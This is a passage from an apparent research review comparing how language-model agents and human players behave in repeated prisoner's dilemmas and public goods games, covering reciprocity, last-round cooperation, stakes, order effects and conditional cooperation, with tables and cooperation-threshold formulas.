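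The researchers also stopped using Llama's one-letter answers. When Llama wrote a long answer and Qwen extracted the choice from it, cooperation rose in the harmony games. They then prompted Llama to work step by step, grouping the outcomes by its own choice and comparing them, and used Qwen to screen the replies for faulty logic. Qwen's own answers had some structure even when they were one letter long.

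Cera Palatsi and colleagues kept the prompt versions that produced the most cooperation where *S* was at least as large as *T*, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. They did not select prompts by their fit to the human data. But people also cooperated most in that part of the grid, so the match there is weaker evidence than the match elsewhere. The screening prompt may also have affected the prisoner's dilemmas. Only one of its six worked examples of good and bad reasoning was a prisoner's dilemma, and it showed a "good" answer that ended in defection. No experiment tested whether this made Qwen more likely to approve defection, but Llama cooperated less than people overall.

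Another difference is that visitors played several games and saw results along the way, while the models played each game with no memory of the others. This could matter because Gächter and colleagues found that temptation affects only people who play several games.

The same model can behave very differently under a different procedure. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen2.5-7B had to reply with a single letter in each of 100 rounds. It cooperated every time, even after being told that its partner would keep changing, whereas people with changing partners cooperated 28.5% of the time. Qwen was the model closest to the Nash equilibrium in the Barcelona games, but here it was as far from it as possible. In Bin Tareaf's repeated games, neither Qwen nor Llama stayed within the human range.

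The most convincing test would use games that people have not played yet. Llama's registered predictions for 320 such games, which extend *S* and *T* to every whole number from 0 to 20, sometimes differ sharply from the Nash equilibrium. With *S* at 12 and *T* at 18, about 47% of players cooperate at the equilibrium, while Llama's pattern implies far fewer. People had not yet played these games when Cera Palatsi and colleagues published the predictions in November 2025.

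### GPT-3.5 and the size of the stakes

In an early comparison, *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. According to Teo, it cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. This result helped to establish the idea that language models are more cooperative than humans. But the human figure came from earlier literature, and the gap is hard to interpret unless the model and the people faced the same payoffs, because cooperation among the Californian students rose from well below 37% to well above it when only the reward for mutual cooperation changed.

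*Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) avoided that problem by repeating one human experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, in which 162 Japanese students played 30 one-shot games with stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen. Each student could keep the money or give it to the other player, who would receive double. All the payoffs grow in proportion to the stake, so the three indices and the equilibrium stay the same. The students still cooperated less when more money was at stake. Other human evidence is mixed. One analysis of the American game show *Friend or Foe?* found no important effect of the stakes, while two studies of *Golden Balls* found less cooperation for larger jackpots.

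None of the three models that Polachek and colleagues tested behaved like the students. GPT-4 cooperated much less than people at every stake. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 came close to the human rate at 100 yen, but cooperated slightly more as the stakes rose. The order of the games had a stronger effect than the money. All three models cooperated most in whichever game came first and least in the last. A researcher who always presented the stakes from small to large would have seen cooperation fall as the money increased, and could easily have mistaken this for the human effect. The researchers could detect the order effect because they had randomised the order across 400 simulated students per model.

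Newer models remain sensitive to the size of the numbers. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round games with five commercial models and multiplied every payoff by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the factor, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%. Rates shifted most with factors below 1, which turn the payoffs into small decimals. Between 1 and 1,000, the models followed no common trend. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the models responded to the size of the payoffs or to the way the numbers were written. The percentages are not comparable with human one-shot rates, because the games were repeated and the prompts told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

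## Reciprocity and the last round in repeated games

When the same two people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, defecting can lose a player more points than it gains. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points that round. But if the other player then stops cooperating too, both earn 1 point a round from then on instead of 3. The temptation to defect therefore depends on how many rounds remain.

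Experimenters control whether players know which round is the last. In a finite game, everyone knows the number of rounds from the start. In an indefinite game, a random draw after each round decides whether there will be another, so players can't know whether the current round is the last. The chance of another round is called the continuation probability. If it is 0.75, for example, a game lasts four rounds on average.

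### Indefinite games between people

People cooperate more when the continuation probability is higher. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) ran games of indefinite length, with finite games as controls. The prospect of further rounds made people significantly less opportunistic, by close to the amount theory predicts.

Most people seem to follow one of a few simple strategies. Some defect in every round. Some play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Others use grim trigger, cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) lists eight strategies that cover more than 75% of the human samples in three earlier studies, and names these three as the ones people tend to favour. When the game is likely to end soon and the temptation payoff is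 far above the reward, 70% to 90% of the strategies people use are closest to constant defection. Tit for tat is more common when the game is likely to last and the reward is closer to the temptation payoff.

### The belief that makes cooperation worth the risk

A player who opens with cooperation risks meeting a partner who always defects. Suppose players can choose only between always defecting and grim trigger. The table gives a player's expected total points at two continuation probabilities.

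| Your strategy | Partner's strategy | Continuation probability 0.5 | Continuation probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | Grim trigger | 6 | 12 |
| **Always defect** | Grim trigger | 6 | 8 |
| **Grim trigger** | Always defect | 1 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | Always defect | 2 | 4 |

For instance, the 8 in the last column is 5 points from the first round plus 1 point from each of the three further rounds you can expect.

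When the chance of another round is 0.75, grim trigger earns an average of 4 points more than constant defection if the partner also uses grim trigger, and 1 point less if the partner always defects. If *p* is the chance that the partner uses grim trigger, the two strategies have the same expected earnings when 4*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* is 0.2. A player who thinks *p* is higher than this expects to earn more with grim trigger. When the chance of another round is 0.5, grim trigger earns the same as constant defection if the partner uses grim trigger, and still earns 1 point less if the partner always defects. Even a player who is certain that the partner will use grim trigger then expects to earn no more by cooperating.

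For any payoffs, with δ as the continuation probability, the two strategies pay equally when

$$p\left(\frac{R-\delta P}{1-\delta}-T\right)=(1-p)(P-S)$$

The left side is the expected gain from cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is the expected loss from cooperating once with a defector. Solving for *p* gives

$$p^*=\frac{(1-\delta)(P-S)}{(1-\delta)(P-S)+R-(1-\delta)T-\delta P}$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this simplifies to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). The required chance is 0.5 when the continuation probability δ is 0.6, and about 0.06 when δ is 0.9.

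The threshold predicts human play better than the Nash equilibrium does. When the continuation probability is below 0.5 in this game, no equilibrium sustains cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011) found that in such games people cooperate less as they gain experience, until cooperation is rare. But an equilibrium with cooperation isn't enough to make most people cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) pooled data from many experiments and concluded that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating makes sense despite considerable doubt about the partner, which means that *p\** has to be low. At a continuation probability of 0.51, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player would need to be over 92% sure of the partner.

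The formula describes games and is of little use for understanding individuals, since two people facing the same *p\** of 0.2 can have different beliefs about their partners. It also covers only two strategies.

### Finite games between people

Textbook game theory uses backward induction to predict that players who know which round is last will never cooperate. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both players defect. Neither player therefore gains anything by cooperating in round nine, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

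People cooperate in finite games, and most of the defection comes late. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new experiment. They found that the payoffs and the number of rounds strongly affect how much people cooperate at the start, although under backward induction neither should matter. After playing several such games, people typically cooperate until some late round and then defect. With further experience that round moves earlier, so cooperation slowly unravels from the end, the direction backward induction suggests. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at between 10% and 20%.

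Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that early cooperation can be rational if players are unsure about each other's options, motives or behaviour. In a ten-round game with the usual payoffs, a little doubt is enough. Suppose your partner either always defects or uses grim trigger. Cooperating for as long as the partner does and defecting in round ten earns 32 points against grim trigger and 9 against constant defection. Defecting throughout earns 14 and 10. The first plan is better if the chance of meeting grim trigger is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

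An agent that matches people should therefore respond to the continuation probability, reciprocate, and defect more as a known end approaches.

### Small open models against the human record

In SILICA's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, none of the twelve models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20% to 50%. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds, and the other two in 7% and 0%. Only three showed the decline in cooperation seen in humans, which Bin Tareaf defined as a drop of at least 10 percentage points over the game in the typical run. Six showed no decline because they made the same choice in practically every round of every run.

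A real group of people can fall outside the human range. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses data from an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which people played 100 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Those who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time, too often to pass SILICA's test. Those who had a new partner each round cooperated 28.5% of the time. The difference between these rates is a better test for an agent than either rate alone, because it shows whether people cooperate in order to keep a particular partner cooperating.

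None of the five models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reproduced the human drop in cooperation when partners change. Gemma came closest, but its cooperation fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones. Falcon stayed above 87% in both conditions and Qwen stayed at 100%. Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%. Phi's rate with a fixed partner was almost exactly the human rate with changing partners, so a researcher who looked only at the cooperation rate, and not at how it changed between conditions, could have mistaken it for a match.

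However, the models played under different conditions from the humans. In the "changing" partners condition, the prompt stated that the model's opponent would change, but the model actually played a single agent without memory. The prompt also described the model as a human with limited ability to compute optimal strategies, and each model played each condition once. The experiment shows that telling these models that their partners would change did not make them more cautious, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond if their partners really changed.

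SILICA's results are also hard to interpret because they come from games between two copies of the same model. If both copies cooperate in every round, they may be cooperating unconditionally, or they may be playing tit for tat and never retaliating because neither defects. Distinguishing between these strategies requires pairing the model with a partner that sometimes defects.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in older models

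In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) scripted a partner that defects in the first round and cooperates in the remaining nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round one and then defected in every later round. A tit-for-tat player would have cooperated again from round three, so GPT-4's play here was grim trigger.

The researchers tested whether the prompt explained why GPT-4 rarely returned to cooperation. They changed the order and labels of the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and lengthened the game, but it still rarely did so. When they told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start, which earns the most points. It did begin to cooperate again when they added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. People are also more forgiving when they know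 that mistakes can happen, although the human evidence comes from games of indefinite length.

Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 also did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the probability of the game continuing changed. Against a partner who always cooperated, it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, although defecting in the last round would have earned it 82.

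Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4, after telling them that the opponent might be a person or a machine. For some players, GPT-4 chose its moves directly, while for the rest it predicted the person's next move before choosing its own. With the prediction step, mutual cooperation was slightly more common and people more often believed they were playing another human, but their scores in the prisoner's dilemma were no higher. The experiment shows that a change of prompt can make GPT-4 a somewhat better partner, but not how close either version came to a human one, because nobody played against another person.

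Fontana and colleagues tested reciprocity with a different partner, one that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability. The researchers first checked that the models could answer questions about the payoffs and the record of play, and they rewrote the prompt until Llama 2 could. All three models tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, and seldom retaliated when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its partner always cooperated, which Fontana and colleagues considered closer to human behaviour.

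A random partner is a poor test of strategic reciprocity because nothing the model does can influence it. The most profitable response is to defect in every round, so Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gave up points by cooperating, perhaps because they did not detect that the partner was random. People in ordinary experiments play with partners who do respond to their choices, so the claim that these models are nicer than humans rests on a comparison of two different situations.

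### Reciprocity and last-round choices in newer models

Affonso's experiments include much newer models and, unlike many other experiments, state the number of rounds in the prompt. The table gives each model's cooperation rates in three of the ten rounds, and its rates after its partner cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
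|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 59% | 59% | 92% | 4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% | 9% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 90% | 47% | 2% | 72% | 2% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Most of these models reciprocated strongly. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, whatever its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not in the table, cooperated in 14% of rounds after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected, a pattern unlike any common human strategy.

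The models differ much more in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of the 61 games in the tenth. This is an extreme version of the human endgame effect, and it resembles the plan that earned 32 points in the example above. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth round as in the ninth, and far more often than humans, 10% to 20% of whom cooperate in the last round.

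Affonso also calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, like grim trigger, because they cooperate after fewer than 3% of their partners' defections. That figure doesn't show whether they hold grudges, because tit for tat also defects after every defection. The two strategies differ only once the partner has returned to cooperation, a situation Akata and colleagues built into their test. Affonso also applies the label inconsistently, classing GPT-4.1 with the Claude models although it cooperates after 1.5% of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

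The percentages in the table cover ten games, only four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Three are public goods games, and one is about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, where the more profitable choice depends on how many others go. The Claude, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 figures also come only from games against fixed strategies (72 games for Opus 4.6), so the gap between Opus 4.6's 57% and the human 10% to 20% may partly reflect different partners.

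### What last-round cooperation shows

Cooperation in the last round can't earn anything in return. Affonso therefore suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself, and adds that their written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. Affonso also allows that the models may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices.

Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 5% of its partners' defections, so it certainly doesn't value cooperation unconditionally. At most, it values returning a partner's cooperation for its own sake.

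Even that may be too much to infer. If Opus 4.6 had kept to its average response rates in round ten, it would have cooperated in 57% of games, provided that about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. The corresponding figure for the round before is 58%. So nothing unusual needs to have happened at the end. A short program that copies its partner's last move, with no values and no information about the number of rounds, would also cooperate in the last round with any partner who had just cooperated. The obvious check would be to compare last-round choices by whether the partner had just cooperated or defected, but Affonso does not report them separately.

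GPT-4 also cooperated in the last round with a partner who had always cooperated, but Akata and colleagues described it as selfish and unforgiving and suggested that it might be unable to reason by backward induction. Researchers have therefore drawn opposite conclusions about two models from the same last-round choice, depending on how the models behaved in the rest of the game.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can distinguish between kinds of game and still ignore the last round. Teo gave Qwen 2.5 models a public goods game with either a known number of rounds or a stated continuation probability. Like people, the models cooperated more in the indefinite version. But when the prompt explicitly marked the final round, they did not defect in it. Teo concludes that the models respond to the general category of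 game and do not work out what their position in it implies.

These Qwen models are much weaker than Opus 4.6, and it is hard to believe that Opus 4.6 could not work out that round ten of ten is the last. All 25 of Affonso's models did reasonably well in games that require several steps of strategic reasoning. The difference between Claude versions is also evidence against simple oversight. Sonnet 4.5 cut its cooperation almost in half in the last round, while the newer Sonnet 4.6 did not cut it at all. If last-round cooperation came only from a failure to think ahead, the newer model should be more likely to defect. A learned habit of reciprocating, which the model could override but usually doesn't, fits both this change and the steady rates from round nine to round ten. It is unclear whether such a habit should be called a value.

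Last-round defection is also weak evidence of careful reasoning. A model may have learned from textbooks that players defect at the end, and one of Bin Tareaf's models sometimes did so even when cooperating gave the highest payoff in every round. Gemini 3 Pro's switch from 54% to 0% shows that it uses the round number, but it could do that by following a memorised rule.

Some experiments cannot show how models behave in a known last round, because the models are not told how many rounds there will be. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prompt gave the current round but not the total, and models cooperated in 89% to 95% of choices through to the fifteenth and last round. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. The models had no known end from which to reason backwards, and the paper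 now includes a correction.

One way to study the same puzzle in people is to replace their partner with a machine. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robot opponents. Cognitive ability predicted who played optimally and who made errors, while other personal differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation. So among people, at least, failing to find the best strategy is separate from being inclined to cooperate.

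The separation should be easier with a language model, because a researcher can write the history of the game. The researcher could give the same model an identical record of nine cooperative rounds, saying in one case that this is round ten of ten and in another that it is round ten of twenty. If the model makes the same choice in both cases, the researcher could ask it what each choice would earn over the rest of the game, to check whether it understands when no rounds remain. The researcher could then raise the temptation payoff in the last round alone, from 5 points to 10 or 50. A model that understands the position and still cooperates is giving up a known number of points, and the payoff at which it stops cooperating would measure how much it values returning the other player's cooperation.

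## The decline of contributions to a public good

Burton-Chellew and West pooled data from 237 versions of the public goods game, with 17,940 participants, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Players contributed an average of 49% of their endowment in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. With an endowment of 20 tokens, that is a drop of about half a token per round.

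The speed of the decline varies between experiments, even when the payoffs are the same. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Teo calculates that their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, nearly twice the pooled average. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same payoffs with 140 students in Zurich but reshuffled the groups every round, and contributions fell by 0.64 tokens a round. An agent whose contributions fall too slowly to match the St. Gallen results could therefore be about right for Zurich, but one whose contributions rise would be wrong for both.

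### Conditional cooperators and imperfect matching

In an ordinary repeated game, it is hard to tell why someone contributes less, because the choice depends partly on a guess about what the others will do. The strategy method removes this guess. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked each player in a one-shot game for an ordinary contribution and for a table showing how much they would contribute at each possible average contribution by the other members, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table counted for one randomly selected member of each group, and the ordinary contributions of the other three determined which row applied. Any row could affect real earnings, so a free rider had good reason to enter zero in every row.

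Half the players were conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with those of the others, and about a third were free riders. In Zurich, the shares were 55% and 23%. Another 12% of the Zurich players contributed more as the others did, up to a point, and less beyond it, while the remaining 10% followed no clear pattern. Simple generosity does not easily explain these results. As *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out, theories of altruism predict that a person contributes the same amount however much the others give.

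Most conditional cooperators don't fully match what others give, and this alone can make contributions fall sharply. Suppose a group has no free riders, and everyone starts at 10 tokens and then gives 90% of the previous round's average. They give 9 tokens in round two, 8.1 in round three and 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9, in round ten. A free rider makes the fall much faster. If three members match the others' average perfectly and the fourth gives nothing, the matchers' contributions drop by a third each round, from 10 tokens to 0.3 by round ten.

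Fischbacher and Gächter checked whether the tables that people had filled in could account for the decline in the repeated game. The average table was close to

$$\text{contribution} = 0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{average contribution of the others}$$

If everyone had applied this rule to the previous round's average, contributions would have dropped from 8 tokens to 4.4 in round two and 2.8 in round three. They fell much more slowly, for two reasons. People revised their expectations only partway towards what they had just seen, giving a weight of about 0.4 to the others' last contributions and about 0.6 to their own earlier expectation. They also gave more than their tables prescribed, especially in the early rounds.

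A simulation with both slow-changing expectations and imperfect matching closely followed the real decline. When Fischbacher and Gächter kept the slow expectations but had simulated players match the contributions they expected from others exactly, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens, so growing pessimism alone does not explain the decline. Giving every simulated player the same average contribution table made little difference until the last few rounds, so the decline does not depend on a mixture of player types.

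### Learning what pays

A rival explanation is that many people contribute because they misunderstand the payoffs, then learn from experience that keeping their tokens earns more. The Zurich students had to answer ten control questions correctly before playing, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, correct answers don't rule out this confusion.

Burton-Chellew and West reasoned that if people learn from their own earnings, they should learn faster when those earnings depend more on their own choices. With a group of *n* players and a marginal per-capita return of *a*, the share of a player's possible range of earnings that the player controls is

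$$\frac{1-a}{(1-a)+a(n-1)}$$

With four players and a return of 0.4, each player controls 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or a third, of their earnings. With twelve players, the share is only 12%, because the contributions of the other eleven obscure the effect of one's own. Across the 237 games, contributions fell faster when players controlled more of their earnings. This share predicted the differences between games better than models based on fairness or generosity did.

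Burton-Chellew and West also had 216 people in Oxford play the game without knowing that other people were involved. The participants put virtual coins into a "black box", which returned an amount that depended on a hidden formula and on the other players. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. When players controlled only 11% or 12% of their earnings, contributions ended at just over 50%. Disappointment with free riders can't explain the decline, because participants didn't know there were any, so learning from earnings is enough to produce one. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports such learning even when the other players were computers choosing at random. But people in the ordinary game have read the rules, and may need to learn much less.

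Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) ran a more direct test in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. They explained the ordinary game to 616 people in Lausanne and varied only the feedback after each round.

| Feedback after each round | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|
| **Own earnings only** | 3.6 points |
| **Others' contributions only** | 1.9 points |
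| **Both** | 3.4 points |
| **Neither** | 1.0 point |

Participants who know what the others contributed can work out their own earnings, so showing them those earnings adds no information. Yet showing the earnings made contributions fall much faster, which is strong evidence that people were learning about the payoffs. Before the game, 82% of participants contributed tokens to a group of computers, which benefited nobody. After the game, only 25% knew that the most profitable contribution does not depend on what the others give.

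The same experiment is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation. Contributions fell 0.9 points a round faster when participants saw the others' contributions than when they saw nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 21 groups received no feedback, and the confidence interval ran from 2.2 points faster to 0.5 points slower. A substantial reaction to other people's contributions is well within that range.

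Other results are hard to explain by confusion. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after the game restarted, although people who had learned that contributing lowered their earnings should have kept their tokens. In a later experiment, matching the others' contributions benefited the group at some levels and not at others. Most of the strong conditional cooperators matched only when it benefited the group, so they must have understood the payoffs fairly well. However, Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015) report in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* that conditional cooperation disappears when players can more clearly see the consequences of cooperating.

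The two sides also disagree about whether people keep the same rule throughout a game. In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) had 134 people play a two-player version and fill in a new table every round. Fewer than a third of those who began as perfect matchers still usually matched in the last five rounds, and many switched to giving nothing, regardless of what their partner did. More than three quarters of those who began by giving nothing continued to do so. Fischbacher and Gächter had found similar tables before and after ten rounds of play, but each of their participants filled in only one table and so had less chance to learn from the task. *Cycles of conditional cooperation in a real-time voluntary contribution mechanism*, by Levati and Zultan, used a different method and found that conditional cooperation remained stable while contributions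 fell.

The human decline probably has both causes. The Lausanne results show that learning about payoffs matters, while confusion can't easily explain the restart or the selective matching. An agent could therefore produce a human-like decline in at least two ways. Teo's language-model agents had the information for both, because the prompt listed their own earnings and the other members' contributions in every earlier round.

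### Qwen 2.5 in 360 settings

Most comparisons use models from different companies, which makes it hard to tell why their behaviour differs. Teo's June 2026 experiment used only the Qwen 2.5 family. It varied model size (six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters), randomness in the replies (five levels), numerical compression (two levels), training (base or instruction-tuned) and wording (neutral, cooperative or competitive). In each of the 360 combinations, 24 groups of four agents played the St. Gallen game for ten rounds.

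Average contributions rose at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round, while contributions by people in St. Gallen fell by 0.91. The few settings in which the models' contributions fell all used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording. The steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round, close to the figure for Zurich, but a decline at only one model size is weak evidence about the model family as a whole.

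Teo then used a version of the strategy method, asking a model to suppose that the other three members would each contribute a certain amount, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and then to choose its own contribution. The slope is the number of extra tokens the model contributed for each extra token from the others.

| Model size | Slope, depending on the randomness setting |
|---|---|
| **1.5 billion parameters** | 0.12 to 0.23 |
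| **7 billion parameters** | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| **32 billion parameters** | 0.47 to 0.70 |

Teo gives a slope range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The largest model's slope was within this range at three of the five randomness settings and just below it at the other two. The model responded more strongly than the average Zurich student, whose slope was 0.425, partly because that average includes free riders with a slope of zero. So the largest model gave fairly human answers when asked directly how it would respond to others, but it did not reproduce the human decline in contributions.

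In Teo's comparison of known and open-ended games, only the instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters responded to the difference, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. This is a sensible response. If the others contribute everything until someone stops, and nothing after that, a player who keeps all 20 tokens earns 44 instead of 32 in that round, but only 20 in each later one. At an 80% chance of continuing, four more rounds are expected on average, so the player gains 12 tokens at first but can expect to lose 48 afterwards.

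The same model responded little to an explicit statement that the current round was the last. However, the example prompt for this test describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds and then states that this is the final round. It also requests only a number. A model given these instructions had contradictory information and could not reason about it in writing, so the test is weak evidence about backward induction.

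### Human starts and different endings in SILICA

Bin Tareaf used the same payoffs, with four copies of one model in each group and 30 runs per model. The table gives average contributions without punishment. The twelfth model, R1-Distill, completed too few runs to include.

| | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human benchmark** | 50% | 15% |
| **Programmed conditional cooperator** | 48% | 7% |
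| **Qwen3-32B** | 15% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 50% | 50% |
| **Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B** | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 40% | 48% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 54% | 78% |
| **Phi-3 mini** | 53% | 79% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 57% | 79% |
| **Qwen1.5-7B** | 50% | 89% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 55% | 97% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 50% | 99% |

Eight of the eleven models passed the equivalence test in round one, and none passed in round ten. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell by at least 10 points, and they started far below people's. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start.

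The first-round matches with human contributions are not very informative, because half the endowment is also the middle of the scale. A model could contribute 10 of its 20 tokens without weighing its own interest against the group's as people do.

The human benchmark for round ten is rather low. Contributions that started at 49% and fell 2.4 points a round, as in the pooled data, would still be at 27% in round ten. This doesn't affect the result, since none of the models ended within 10 points of 27% either. Contributions can also decline in this set-up. Those of Bin Tareaf's programmed conditional cooperator fell from 48% to 7% in the same environment, although those of a simple payoff learner fell by only 3 points.

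### Why a human rule can lead to the wrong path

Teo's explanation is that a language model has a fixed response to each type of game and does not revise its expectations during play. On this view, the 32-billion-parameter model can state how it would respond to a given contribution but does not apply that rule from round to round.

However, a model could apply its rule in every round and still contribute more over time, because its contributions depend on both the slope of the rule and the amount the model gives when the others give nothing. In the two hypothetical groups below, every member gives an extra 0.6 tokens for each token in the previous round's average.

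| Contribution when others give nothing | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 tokens** | 10 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| **5 tokens** | 10 | 11 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 12.5 |

Both groups have the same slope, well inside Teo's human range, but contributions fall in one and rise in the other. If *c* is the contribution when the others give nothing and *k* is the slope, a group with *k* below 1 moves towards

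$$\frac{c}{1-k}$$

For the average Zurich table, contributions would settle at 0.956 / 0.575, or 1.7 tokens, so a group that starts at 8 would decline a great deal. With neutral wording, Teo's largest instruction-tuned model contributed 8 tokens in the final round. If it had reached that level by applying a slope between 0.47 and 0.70, it would give between 2.4 and 4.2 tokens to a group that gave nothing. People who react to others just as strongly but give almost nothing to free riders would end up contributing much less.

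Comparing slopes therefore can't show whether the model doesn't follow its rule or has a more generous rule than people do. Fischbacher and Gächter's method could distinguish the two. They used each person's strategy-method table and stated expectation of what others would contribute to predict that person's contribution in every round, then compared the prediction with the actual contribution. The same comparison for a language model would require its answers to the strategy method, its stated expectation in each round and its record of play.

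A model may also draw the wrong conclusion about payoffs when it plays in a group of its own copies. In a human group, those who contribute less than the others earn more, whereas copies of one model tend to contribute similar amounts. If all four give 5 tokens, each earns 23, and if all four give 15, each earns 29. An agent that reviewed its earnings would see that it earned most in the rounds when it contributed most, and might conclude that it should contribute more. This could help explain the upward drift, but neither experiment tested it. The use of copies can't explain why contributions didn't decline through imperfect matching, since Fischbacher and Gächter's simulated groups declined even when all the players were identical.

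### Larger models whose contributions fall

Contributions fall in some groups of language models. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 play ten rounds in groups of ten. In the baseline groups, the models typically contributed about 55% of what they had at the start, and contributions fell by an estimated 3.1 percentage points a round. GPT-4.1's contributions started highest and fell fastest. The estimates suggest that Gemini's contributions held steady or rose slightly.

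These models were larger than those Teo and Bin Tareaf tested, and they had to do more before each choice. They wrote out their reasoning about the previous round and predicted the other players' average contribution, and every three rounds they summarised their recent thinking. A model may be more likely to cut its own contribution if it has just written that it expects others to contribute less. Hu and colleagues did not run the game without these steps, so we can't tell from their results whether the prompts or the models themselves caused the difference.

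The models in this experiment responded to the rest of the group. When one of the ten players was a program that always contributed everything, the downward trend nearly disappeared, and with two such programs contributions rose. But the models contributed less than they predicted others would give. In the Zurich sessions, people's average contributions were also almost always below what they expected from the others.

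The percentages are not directly comparable with the human ones, because players carried their wealth over from round to round and the experimenters tripled everything in the pool. Each player started with 10 tokens and would have had 196,830 at the start of round ten if everyone had contributed everything in every round. In the human experiments, players received the same number of tokens every round, so a model that contributed a smaller share in round ten may have been reacting to the larger stakes.

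## Punishment of free riders

In the public goods games described so far, people who resent a free rider can do little except contribute less, which also hurts the other contributors. Many experimenters therefore add a second stage to each round, in which members see each other's contributions and can pay to reduce another member's earnings. In a common version, each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 tokens from the target.

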